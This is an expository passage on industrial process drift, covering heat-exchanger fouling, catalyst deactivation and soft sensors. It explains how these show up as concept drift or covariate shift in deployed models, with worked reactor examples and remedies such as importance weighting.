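# Industrial Process Drift as Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning

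## How process plants change and why their models lose accuracy

Process drift is a slow change in how an industrial plant behaves. Deposits build up inside the equipment, catalysts weaken, instruments wear, and raw materials vary from month to month. Plants also depend on models fitted to past operating data, some to estimate quantities that can't be measured quickly and others to choose the next control actions. If the plant changes and the model doesn't, the model's errors grow. In machine learning terms, this can be concept drift, where the relation between a model's inputs and its target changes, or covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes. Chemical plants are a good place to study the problem because engineers know many of the physical causes and laboratory measurements eventually provide true values to compare with the model's predictions.

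### What changes in a running plant

Oil refineries, power stations and many chemical plants run continuous processes, in which material moves through the equipment without interruption. They typically stop for maintenance once or twice a year, though some chemical plants run for more than one or two years between shutdowns, and a blast furnace can run for four to ten years. So the equipment ages while it is running, but operators have to make the same product at the end of a run as at the beginning.

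The most common form of ageing is fouling, the build-up of unwanted material on a surface. In a refinery, hot product streams warm crude oil in a train of heat exchangers before a furnace heats it to distillation temperature. Joshi (2023), in *Crude Heat Exchanger Fouling*, reports from field data that a clean train delivers the oil to the furnace at 250–260 °C, while a badly fouled one delivers it at close to 200 °C. The furnace must then burn more fuel, and once it reaches its limit the refinery must process less crude. Fouling usually takes six to eighteen months to become this severe. The rate depends heavily on the oil, and the coefficient in Joshi's growth formula is about fifty times larger for the worst crudes than for the best. A blend in which heavy components called asphaltenes have already come out of solution can foul the train in weeks, though refineries run such blends only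 by mistake.

Engineers track fouling through the fouling resistance, R = 1/U − 1/U_clean, where U is the exchanger's overall heat-transfer coefficient. They have used two simple growth laws for decades. In one, R rises at a constant rate. In the other, dR/dt = m − ψR, where m is the rate of deposition and ψ sets how fast the flow strips material off, so R climbs and then levels out at m/ψ. Casolo (2026), in *Classical heat exchanger fouling-resistance laws as first-moment identities of additive stochastic deposition*, points out that engineers do not measure R directly. They calculate it from temperatures and flows, and its change between samples is typically smaller than the measurement error. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a second difficulty, which is that the plant's controllers compensate for fouling as it develops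 and so mask it in the other measurements.

Catalysts, the materials that speed up a reaction, decay as well. Their decay is usually measured by activity, the current reaction rate divided by the rate when fresh. In *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*, Argyle and Bartholomew (2015) report that this decay takes from seconds, for catalysts that crack heavy oil, to five or ten years, for the iron catalyst in an ammonia plant. They list six mechanisms, including poisoning by impurities, fouling by carbon deposits (coke) and loss of surface area through heat. The feedstock matters here too, since crude oil contains sulfur, vanadium and nickel, which poison many refinery catalysts. Some poisoning is reversible. A cracking catalyst weakened by nitrogen compounds in the feed generally recovers within hours or days of their removal, but sulfur poisoning is permanent on most metals.

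As a catalyst loses activity, operators raise the reaction temperature to keep conversion (the share of the feed that reacts) constant. Baerns (2011), in *Deactivation of heterogeneous catalysts*, illustrates this practice with the manufacture of ethylene oxide. The record of such a reactor shows steady conversion and a slowly rising temperature, so someone who looked only at conversion would miss the catalyst's loss of activity.

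Instruments also develop faults gradually, for example when a sampling line clogs and the analyser gives false readings. Maintenance reverses much of the ageing in one step. Joshi shows an exchanger that was cleaned on day 360, after which fouling followed the same trend as before. He also shows fouling that fell for a while without cleaning, which he and his co-workers have not been able to explain.

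### Soft sensors and model predictive controllers

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, such as product purity, from easy measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow. The main users are refineries, steel mills, polymer plants and cement works. They need soft sensors because measuring the true purity requires drawing a sample and analysing it in a laboratory, usually once per eight-hour shift or once a day (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*). These laboratory results serve as the model's labels, so labels are scarce. Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* describes a distillation column at an ethylene plant in Oita where the database stores operating data every hour and the laboratory measures the content of benzene, toluene and similar compounds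 about once a day. Over a year that makes 8,760 rows of inputs and about 365 true values.

To build a soft sensor, engineers take historical data and remove rows with outliers or gaps, and usually also input rows with no matching laboratory value. They fit a model, normally a linear one first, and test it on held-out data. If it passes, they run it in the plant's control system and compare it with laboratory measurements for a time. According to Lawrence and colleagues, it serves as a measuring device inside a control loop only after that comparison, and the panel operator then takes it over.

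A model predictive controller is often at the other end of that loop, and it contains a model of how each adjustable setting affects each outcome. At every step, it predicts the effects of possible moves some way ahead, picks the moves that best meet the targets within the plant's limits, carries out the first one, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. On a distillation column, the outcomes might be the purity of the top and bottom products, the moves would be changes to temperature set-points, and the disturbances would include the feed's flow and composition. Engineers obtain the model by running a test on the plant and recording how it responds, which Kano and Ogawa say sometimes takes two weeks.

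These controllers are profitable because they reduce variation, which lets the plant run closer to its limits. At Mitsubishi Chemical, projects built around them improved energy use and capacity by 3 to 5% on average. At Oita, the benzene-and-toluene figure is one of those limits, and operators had to keep a wide margin from it because they got only one true value a day. A soft sensor would let them narrow the margin, but they could narrow it too far if the sensor were inaccurate.

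A controller may remain stable even with a poor model, since Kano and Ogawa report stable operation with errors of about 50% in the controller's model parameters. Performance is more sensitive to model-plant mismatch, the gap between what the controller's model predicts and what the plant does. The larger this gap, the less safely the plant can run near a limit. For soft sensors, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that new sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules. Their list of triggers includes sensor drift, feedstock changes and equipment maintenance. For example, a model fitted to a dirty heat exchanger becomes inaccurate once the exchanger is cleaned.

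Engineers have long called this loss of accuracy the main problem with soft sensors, and it was the top complaint in a 2009 survey of Japanese plants.

### Drift as a slow parameter

The physical story has a compact mathematical form. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, write the plant as two coupled equations:

dx/dt = f(x, u, p)

dp/dτ = g(x, p), with τ = εt and 0 < ε ≪ 1

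Here x stands for the plant's fast states, such as temperatures and concentrations, and u for the known inputs, such as feed rates. The parameters p, such as a reaction rate constant or a heat-transfer coefficient, also change, but on the slow time τ. If a reactor settles within an hour of a disturbance and its catalyst lasts a year, ε is about 1/9,000.

When a neural network or any other model is fitted to a record of x and u, p is a hidden variable because it is not among the inputs and the network's weights have no physical meaning. Over a short record p hardly changes, so the fit amounts to f(x, u, p₀), where p₀ is the value of p at the time. According to Hammond and colleagues, the data do not correct this because the record may be short compared with the drift, and the drift's effect within the record may be smaller than the measurement noise. They add that plants often do not measure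 p directly, so modelers cannot simply add it as an input.

Suppose the furnace inlet temperature in the refinery example above falls from 255 °C to 200 °C at a constant rate over twelve months. A two-week plant test would cover a drop of about 2 °C, which ordinary variation in the crude and its flow could easily hide. The other 53 °C would come later, when the model is already in service.

Hammond and colleagues use a toy system that allows one to follow the error exactly. It has a single state and a single parameter, dx/dt = −px + 1 + u and dp/dt = 0.01(x − p), with x starting at 0, p at 1, and the input u falling by 0.01 per unit of time. They trained a small network on the period up to t = 15 and validated it on data up to t = 20. Solving the equations, and then solving them again with p held at its starting value, gives these approximate figures:

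| Time t | True p | True x | x if p had stayed at 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 80 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 23% |

When validation ends, the frozen model is off by 2%, an error that a little noise in the readings would hide, so a reviewer would have had good reason to approve it then. The model does not change afterwards, but its error grows more than tenfold.

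The scheme suits fouling and catalyst decay. It suits cleaning, a new catalyst or a switch of crude much less well, because these make p jump. Hammond and colleagues restrict their argument to gradual drift in one direction that leaves the structure of the system intact. Because g depends on x, how fast the plant ages depends on how people run it. The present value of p therefore depends on the whole history since the last cleaning, which today's readings alone do not show.

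### A reactor that ages on two timescales

*Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* (Bogojeski, Sauer and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between the Technical University of Berlin and the chemical company BASF, addresses this dependence on history. In its example, unfavourable conditions early in a heat exchanger's run leave the first patches of coke, which are too small to affect heat transfer at the time. But more coke forms on them, and after weeks of normal operation the exchanger's performance declines faster than that of one that had a better start.

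The data come from a large BASF reactor that oxidises a gas over a fixed bed of catalyst particles. Coke collects between the particles and raises the pressure drop across the bed. Every four to seven days, when the pressure drop reaches about 70 millibar, the operators burn the coke off with air and nitrogen. Some residue always remains and accumulates from one cycle to the next, and after 6 to 24 months the operators replace the entire bed. The data cover seven years and three catalyst charges, with 327 cycles remaining after outliers were removed.

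Bogojeski and colleagues compared five methods for forecasting the pressure drop over the rest of a cycle, given the planned operating conditions. Three compute each forecast directly from the inputs supplied. The other two, an echo state network and an LSTM, are recurrent neural networks that carry an internal state forward from hour to hour. They first ran all five methods on a simulated reactor with 50 years of clean data, in which catalyst activity was a hidden variable. For the real reactor, they trained on the first two catalyst charges and tested on the third. The scores below are R², where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

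| Method | Carries a state forward | Simulated reactor, test cycles | BASF reactor, training cycles | BASF reactor, new catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | no | 0.916 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Kernel regression | no | 0.941 | 0.794 | −0.160 |
| Feed-forward network | no | 0.946 | 0.976 | 0.495 |
| Echo state network | yes | 0.991 | 0.790 | 0.584 |
| LSTM | yes | 0.997 | 0.717 | 0.593 |

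On the simulated reactor, the recurrent networks were nearly perfect. The other three models captured the immediate effects of temperature and flow well enough, but predicted a roughly linear decline instead of an accelerating one. The recurrent networks' result is encouraging because it means a model with memory can reconstruct hidden decay if the record includes what drives it and starts from a known condition, such as a fresh burn-off.

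Prediction was harder on the real reactor's data. On the new catalyst, kernel regression did worse than a constant guess would have, with an average error of 8.8 millibar against 2.4 in training. The two recurrent networks did best, at about 2.8 millibar, but their R² still fell considerably. The comparison is between cycles the models had already fitted and cycles from a new catalyst charge, so it mixes overfitting to a small, noisy data set with the effect of the new catalyst. Bogojeski and colleagues blame both. A test on unused cycles from the first two charges would have separated the two effects.

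They also warn about using temperature as a model input where operators raise it to offset a catalyst's loss of activity, because the temperature then depends partly on the quantity the model is supposed to forecast. Such a model can score very well on historical data and then do much worse in use, when future temperatures are only planned.

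## Covariate shift, concept drift and recurring contexts

Engineers explain an ageing plant by its physical causes. Machine learning researchers usually describe the same trouble through the data and leave the cause open. Let x be a model's inputs, such as temperatures and flows, and y its target, such as product purity. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

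P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) describes which operating conditions occur and how often. P(y|x), the relation a soft sensor has to learn, describes which target values go with given inputs. Either can change after engineers fit a model.

### Definitions

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs (also called covariates), while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a unit may run at higher flows than before while any given flow and temperature still yield the same purity. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same readings now go with a different purity. Label shift is a change in P(y), the distribution of target values, while P(x|y) stays the same.

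*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), the standard survey of the field, uses the example of someone who follows property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwellings are relevant to this reader and articles about holiday homes are not. If the news portal hires an editor with a different style, the inputs change but the reader's interests don't. If a crisis leads to more articles about dwellings, the share of relevant articles rises, which is label shift. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, the same articles about dwellings become irrelevant, which is concept drift.

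Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one of the four distributions above forces a change in at least one other. Suppose 10% of a plant's batches are off-specification, and a certain temperature reads high in 90% of the bad batches and 20% of the good ones. The chance that a batch with a high reading is bad is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. If poor raw material raises the share of bad batches to 50% and the 90% and 20% rates stay the same, that chance becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. This is pure label shift, but it changes P(y|x), and it also changes P(x), since high readings now occur in 55% of batches instead of 27%.

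Covariate shift and concept drift also differ in the data needed to detect them. Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, which a plant records continuously. Detecting concept drift typically requires labelled data (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026), which for a soft sensor means waiting for laboratory samples.

### Drifting concepts and hidden contexts

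The phrase "concept drift" dates from the 1980s, when a concept in machine learning was a rule for sorting cases into positive and negative examples. *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) illustrates the problem with weather forecasting. A low barometer reading only sometimes means rain, and for months after a volcanic eruption, good indicators of rain may become poor ones and vice versa. After a wrong forecast, a learner therefore has to determine whether the error came from noise or the start of drift.

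Their program, STAGGER, kept a set of candidate rules, each with one weight for how strongly a match indicated a positive case and another for how strongly a mismatch indicated a negative one. They tested it on a concept that they redefined twice, from "red and squarish" to "small or circular" and then to "blue or green". Accuracy fell immediately after each change, but STAGGER learned the new definition each time. It tolerated errors that always went in one direction but not random errors. A leaky rain gauge, for example, makes one-directional errors because it sometimes reads low but never high. STAGGER also abandoned a rule more slowly the more examples had supported it, which Schlimmer and Granger liked because animals behave the same way. This is a drawback for a model in an industrial plant, because the longer it had worked well, the more slowly it would adapt.

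Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, published as a journal article in 1996, added the idea that drift may have an unseen cause. A hidden context is a condition that affects the target but is missing from the data. For example, rules for predicting the weather vary with the season. Their practical case is a program that moved work between computers in a cluster. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on the mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but the program received only queue lengths. The mix changed over time, and similar mixes came back. Widmer and Kubat therefore had their programs learn from a window of recent examples and, in later versions, keep old rules for reuse.

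A hidden context is a hidden variable in the sense of the previous section. Writing it as h gives

P(y|x) = Σ_h P(y|x, h) P(h|x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. The relation P(y|x, h) can stay fixed for ever and P(y|x) will still drift if h does. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a medical example, to which one can add numbers. Suppose that 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover under some treatment. If severe cases rise from 20% to 60% of the treated patients, recovery falls from 82% to 66%, though the treatment works as well as before. Growing resistance to the drug could produce the same fall. Without a record of severity, the data can't separate the two explanations, and Barboza and colleagues argue that they may call for quite different responses.

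Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on which inputs the model has. For example, if a reactor's output is y = a·x, where x is the feed rate and a is the catalyst activity, and a falls from 1 to 0.8, a model with x as its only input faces concept drift because the slope has changed. For a model with both x and a as inputs, this is covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but their relation to the output has not. Measuring activity would therefore turn the concept drift into covariate shift, but it wouldn't remove the problem. If all the old data came from a fresh catalyst, a hardly varied, and no fitting method could have learned its effect from those data.

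### Patterns in time

Researchers also classify drift by its course over time. Below, A is the old distribution and B the new one.

| Pattern | Course | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden (abrupt) | A until some moment, B afterwards | A replacement sensor has a different calibration |
| Incremental | A turns into B through many intermediate states | A sensor wears and slowly loses accuracy |
| Gradual | A and B alternate, and B becomes more frequent | A reader drifts from one topic to another, with relapses |
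| Recurring | A comes back after an interval | The seasons |

The sensor and reader examples come from Gama and colleagues, who add that a one-off outlier is not drift and needs no adaptation. Fouling is gradual in ordinary English, and Hammond and colleagues use the word that way, but in this vocabulary fouling is incremental drift. Bayram and colleagues report that some authors in the field treat incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift.

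Sudden drift fits formal definitions best. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines a drift by its start and end points, but describes incremental drift as having no distinct states before and after. If an exchanger begins to foul the day after cleaning, the drift has no obvious starting point other than the cleaning itself. Real records also mix the patterns, because fouling is incremental, cleaning is sudden, and the clean state recurs.

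How fast can a concept drift before learning becomes impossible? If the right answer flips at random after every example, no method can follow it. For slower change, Widmer and Kubat cite a result by the theorists Helmbold and Long. Let Δ be the probability that two successive versions of the concept disagree on a random example, ε the highest acceptable chance of misclassifying the next example, and d a measure of how flexible the family of candidate rules is (its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension). Helmbold and Long's algorithm can keep up as long as

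Δ ≤ c ε² / (d ln(1/ε))

for some constant c. Cutting the acceptable error from 10% to 5% reduces the tolerable drift about fivefold. The limit is per labelled example, so a plant with one laboratory value a day faces 24 times as much drift between labels as one that could measure every hour. The theorem concerns yes-or-no rules and worst cases, and I would not use it to set a sampling schedule, but the trade-off between accuracy, drift and labels is general.

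### When covariate shift does harm

If P(y|x) stays the same, it may seem that a model of it should stay good wherever the inputs go. This is true of a model that has the right form. The standard argument, which Tian (2024) sets out in lecture notes, takes a few lines. Suppose the model family p_θ(y|x) contains the truth at θ*, and measure the risk R(θ) by the average of −log p_θ(y|x). Then

R(θ) − R(θ*) = E_x [ KL( p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) ] ≥ 0

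KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a nonnegative measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since the term inside the average is at least zero at every x, θ* is the best choice for any input distribution. Changing P(x) changes only the weights in the average.

A simplified model has no such protection. Let the truth be y = x², with no noise, and let the old inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line has slope Cov(x, x²)/Var(x) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1 and intercept 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the model is

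ŷ = x − 1/6

The line fits the old range well, accounting for 94% of the variance in y with a root-mean-square error of 0.075. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4. If the inputs shift so that they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the root-mean-square error rises to 1.16, about fifteen times as large as before. The relation between x and y has not changed, but the best line for the old range fits the new one poorly. A quadratic fitted to the same old data would have predicted 4 exactly.

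If the true relationship is a straight line and engineers fit a straight line to n noisy points between 0 and 1, the uncertainty of the fitted line at x = 2 is about 5.3 times that at x = 0.5. Both uncertainties shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so enough old data can make them as small as needed, but it cannot remove the error that comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

Recent papers appear to disagree about whether a change in P(x) alone requires a response. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) states that it may need no handling, while Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, hold that the model must be updated. They distinguish "zoom-in" drift, in which the inputs concentrate in a region that the old data covered only thinly and the model learned only roughly, from "expansionary" drift, in which the inputs enter a region that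 the old data never covered. Both papers can be right, depending on the model's form and on where the inputs go. Soft sensors tend to need updating because engineers usually start with a linear model, and few real processes are linear over a wide range.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) provides some evidence that retraining can use many labels for little gain when only the inputs change. It compared policies on artificial data streams. In a stream modelled on STAGGER, where the rule itself changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. When only the inputs changed, retraining raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and used 2,000 labels, which would take more than five years to collect at one laboratory value a day. These input shifts were mild and the new inputs overlapped the old ones well, so the test provides little evidence about expansionary drift.

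### Importance weighting

The textbook remedy for covariate shift comes from statistics. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) had sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, where the people or conditions observed differ in their make-up from the population of interest. The method gives each old example a weight equal to the ratio of the new input density to the old one:

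w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

It works because the average of any loss ℓ over the new inputs equals a weighted average over the old ones:

∫ ℓ(x) p_new(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) w(x) p_old(x) dx

Engineers can therefore use old laboratory values to fit a model for the new conditions, as long as they know how the new inputs are distributed. Shimodaira proved that, with plenty of data, these weights are best when the model's form is wrong and equal weights are best when it is right. For moderate samples, the best weights lie in between.

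In the parabola example, suppose the new inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Old points in that half then get a weight of 2 and the others get 0, and the fitted line becomes ŷ = 1.5x − 0.54. Its typical error on the new inputs is 0.019, a quarter of the original line's 0.075. It does worse elsewhere, predicting −0.54 at x = 0, where the true value is 0 and the original line gave −0.17. Weighting leaves the model a straight line and moves its error to the range the inputs have left, which becomes a problem if the old conditions return.

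It also uses up data. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth about n/E[w²] equally weighted ones, with the average taken over the old inputs. If a single input follows a normal distribution and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, E[w²] = exp(δ²). For a year of daily laboratory values this gives:

| Shift of the mean (standard deviations) | E[w²] | What 365 values are worth |
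|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 284 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 134 |
| 2 | 55 | 7 |
| 3 | 8,100 | less than 1 |

With several independent inputs the squared shifts add up, so ten inputs that each move by half a standard deviation leave about 30 useful values. This estimate assumes that engineers know both densities exactly, but in practice they have to estimate them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weighting can be unstable in finite samples. The right amount of correction depends on the noise level, how wrong the model is, and other factors nobody knows in advance.

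The method fails at x = 2. The old density there is zero, so the ratio has no finite value, and there are no old examples to weight. Collecting more data from the old range wouldn't help.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that the difficulty goes beyond estimation. Probability theory leaves P(y|x) arbitrary wherever P(x) is zero, so a region without old data has no old relation to compare with the new one. Saying that only the inputs changed is therefore an assumption, which has to come from physics or some other outside knowledge. The parabola example made this assumption by stipulating that y = x² holds beyond 1.

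Chen and Xia pair new inputs with old ones so that the total distance is as small as possible, then compare the targets within each pair. This measure always exists and can be estimated from samples, but it can be nonzero even when the relation between inputs and targets stays the same. For the parabola, with old inputs between 0 and 1 and new ones between 1 and 2, it equals 2, the average difference between the new and old values of y.

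Oda deals with the same gap by adding a third verdict, "incomparable", to the usual two. Let Z record whether an example comes from the old or the new period. The information that inputs and target together carry about Z splits exactly:

I(Z; x, y) = I(Z; x) + I(Z; y|x)

The first term on the right measures how far the input distribution has moved, and the second is zero if P(y|x) is the same in both periods. Their sum cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If the inputs alone are nearly enough to tell the periods apart, the first term is almost ln 2, so the second must be small whether or not P(y|x) has changed. Oda's monitor therefore stops reporting whether P(y|x) has changed once the first term passes 90% of ln 2, and recommends collecting new data. That seems to me the right response when a plant is operating under conditions it has never run in before.

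### Real drift, virtual drift and other names

The literature has no settled terms for these kinds of change. The best-known pair, "real" and "virtual" drift, comes from Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*. Real drift is a change in the world, such as a change in fashion. Virtual drift exists only in the computer's model of the world, and arises when the description leaves out relevant features or the training examples arrive in a skewed order. Widmer and Kubat conceded that the two are not always easy to separate. Fouling, for example, fits both definitions. The deposit physically grows, so the drift is real, but it disturbs the model only because the inputs omit the deposit's thickness, so the drift is also virtual.

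Later authors distinguish real from virtual drift by which probability distribution changes, rather than by what changes in the world. They define real drift as a change in P(y|x), and a change in a hidden variable now usually counts as a source of real drift. The definition of virtual drift is less settled. Gama and colleagues list several definitions, including a change in the data that moves the decision boundary and a change that leaves the target concept alone, which are close to opposites. They choose any change in P(x). Barboza and colleagues equate virtual drift with covariate shift, so P(y|x) must stay the same. Cossu and colleagues require that the inputs come from a new region of the input space and that every earlier example keep its classification.

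Bayram and colleagues collected the names used for drift and sorted them by formula. Some papers use "concept drift" for a change in P(y|x), while others use it for any change in P(x, y). "Concept shift" can mean a change in P(y|x), the same change with P(x) held fixed, or a sudden drift of any kind. The table lists the main names.

| What changes | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| P(y\|x), whether or not P(x) does | Concept drift | Real concept drift, concept shift, conditional shift |
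| P(x), while P(y\|x) stays the same | Covariate shift | Virtual drift, sampling shift, feature change, temporary drift |
| P(y), while P(x\|y) stays the same | Label shift | Prior-probability shift, target shift |
| Any part of P(x, y) | Change in the data | Concept drift, dataset shift |

The disagreement is partly about words, but the choice of definition matters because an engineer who reads that a method "handles concept drift" needs to know whether its developers tested it on a changed relation between inputs and output or only on changed inputs. From here on, concept drift means a change in P(y|x), where x is the inputs available to the model. The terms "real" and "virtual" drift appear only where a source depends on them. Process drift keeps its physical meaning, and it may show up in the data as concept drift, covariate shift or both.

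## Which kind of change each plant cause produces

Soft-sensor researchers often use one name for many kinds of plant change. For example, *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (Urhan and Alakent, 2019) applies the term "concept drift" to new raw materials, catalyst deactivation, fouling and seasonal effects. Under the narrower definition, a change in P(y|x), only some of these are concept drift. Whether a particular cause qualifies can differ between plants, depending on what each plant measures and how its operators and controllers respond.

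### A catalyst that loses 30% of its activity

Consider a reactor in which the feed passes through a bed of catalyst and reacts at a rate proportional to the amount still unreacted. The conversion y is then

y = 1 − exp(−a·kτ)

Here, a is the catalyst activity, k is the rate constant with fresh catalyst, and τ is the time the feed spends in the bed. Suppose kτ is 1.609 at 350 °C, so fresh catalyst (a = 1) gives a conversion of 0.80. Engineers fit a soft sensor while the catalyst is fresh, with temperature as its only input. The fit is perfect, so it calculates 1 − exp(−kτ).

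Months later the activity has fallen to 0.7. At 350 °C the exponent is now 0.7 × 1.609 = 1.126, and the conversion is 0.68. Operators who receive laboratory samples will notice the drop and raise the temperature. To restore the conversion to 0.80, a·kτ must equal 1.609 again, so kτ must rise to 1.609/0.7 = 2.30. If the activation energy, which sets how strongly the rate responds to temperature, is 80 kJ/mol, this takes an increase of about 15 °C. The soft sensor then gives a conversion of 1 − exp(−2.30) = 0.90, while the true conversion is 0.80.

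In another plant, an automatic controller takes its conversion value from the soft sensor. At 350 °C the soft sensor keeps giving 0.80, which is the target, so the controller leaves the temperature alone while the true conversion falls from 0.80 to 0.68. Unreacted feed grows from 20% to 32% of the total.

| Activity | Temperature, if operators hold the true conversion at 0.80 | Soft sensor output at that temperature | True conversion, if the controller uses the soft sensor |
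|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 350 °C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 354 °C | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 359 °C | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 365 °C | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The catalyst is the same in both plants, but the data differ. Where operators work from laboratory samples, P(x) shifts up by 15 °C and P(y) stays the same. P(y|x) also changes, because 365 °C used to give a conversion of 0.90 and now gives 0.80. Where the soft sensor is in the control loop, P(x) stays the same, P(y) shifts, and P(y|x) changes at 350 °C. A temperature alarm would catch the decay only in the plant where operators use laboratory samples. If those operators handed their reactor to the controller at 365 °C, the soft sensor would estimate a conversion of 0.90, and the controller would cool the reactor back to 350 °C, undoing their correction.

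The automation company Omron describes the same compensation in industrial heaters. As a heater loses capacity, its controller raises the controller output to compensate, so a rising output is one sign of ageing. Zhai and Shardt treat a soft sensor's decay as a form of model-plant mismatch and have developed an index of how much it harms a control loop containing the sensor. They note that the mismatch may be acceptable at first and become unacceptable over time. Predictions can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict in settings other than plants.

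### Why measuring the hidden variable changes the class

The formula for a hidden context carries over to a hidden variable z that takes continuous values, with an integral in place of the sum:

P(y|x) = ∫ P(y|x, z) P(z|x) dz

In the reactor, z is the catalyst's activity. Chemistry fixes P(y|x, z), but the distribution of z changes as the catalyst decays. Adding the activity to the inputs therefore turns concept drift into covariate shift.

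Barboza and colleagues prove a general version of this. They describe a system by equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The relation between the target and all its direct causes then stays the same unless the target's own equation changes. A soft sensor whose inputs included all the direct causes would therefore face concept drift only if the process itself began to work differently, for instance because a new side reaction started.

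*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves a related result for missing data. Suppose a plant database stores a zero whenever an instrument drops out. In a month with many dropouts, most zeros are missing readings, while in a month with few, a zero may be real, so P(y|x) changes even though the plant doesn't. Adding an indicator that marks missing values turns this into covariate shift. The proof requires dropouts to occur independently of the other inputs or to depend only on inputs that the plant always records. An analyser that fails mostly when the stream it measures is dirty would break that condition.

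In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. After they added education and refitted the model, still on West Virginia data alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues point out that adding an input often costs less than collecting enough new labels to train another model. For a plant with one laboratory value a day, the saving could be large. They knew which variable was missing because they had removed it, whereas plant engineers have to work that out, usually from a short list of candidates.

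Often no instrument measures z. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the target. Activity is one such variable in a reactor under manual control, because it affects conversion directly and temperature through the operators' response. When the distribution of such a variable changes, covariate shift, label shift and concept drift can occur together. In one of their simulations, y rises with x within every environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward.

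The reactor can produce the same reversal. Suppose the operators add only 10 °C of the 15 °C they need. The recorded conversion is then 0.80 at 350 °C and 0.76 at 360 °C, so a line through the records falls by 0.4 percentage points per degree. At a fixed activity, however, conversion rises by about 0.8 points per degree. With full compensation, the line would be flat. Retraining on a whole year of pooled records could therefore make the soft sensor worse. Bogojeski and colleagues warn about using temperature as an input because of this reversal.

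Reddy and colleagues recovered the correct direction by adding summary statistics of x for each environment, such as its mean and spread. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions further. For the reactor, an environment might be one week of operation, and the added input might be the amount of feed processed since the last catalyst change. Barboza and colleagues also prove that a change in the distribution of the hidden variable alters the observed relation between x and y, but not the effect of setting x on purpose at a given value of the hidden variable. A plant test in which engineers change the temperature themselves therefore gives the right sign even where the historical record is misleading.

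Engineers can also calculate the activity from laboratory samples, by solving the conversion formula for a:

a = −ln(1 − y) / kτ

At 365 °C, a laboratory value of 0.80 gives an activity estimate of 0.70. An error of 0.01 in the laboratory value changes this estimate by about 0.02. Activity changes slowly, so yesterday's estimate is usually still accurate enough today. Giving the soft sensor this estimate as an input is arithmetically the same as updating one of its parameters, so "add the hidden variable" and "update the model" can describe the same remedy.

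The factor P(z|x) also depends on what the operators are trying to do. If they held the conversion at 0.80 for a full run, a flexible model fitted to that run would predict 0.80 at every temperature between 350 and 365 °C. It would be right until someone raised the target to 0.85. With fresh catalyst, reaching 0.85 takes about 357 °C, where the model would still predict 0.80. Raising the target changes P(y|x) even though the catalyst hasn't changed.

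### The causes one by one

The table applies this reasoning to a soft sensor whose inputs are ordinary temperatures, pressures and flows.

| Cause | What the inputs usually lack | P(x) | P(y\|x) | Pattern in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Thickness of the deposit | Moves if controllers compensate | Changes | Incremental |
| Catalyst decay | Activity | Moves if operators hold the conversion | Changes | Incremental, or sudden after poisoning |
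| Feedstock change | Composition | Moves as far as readings or controllers respond | Changes | Sudden, and recurring if a supplier returns |
| Drift of an input sensor | The sensor's error | Moves, unless a controller uses the sensor | Changes | Incremental, then sudden at recalibration |
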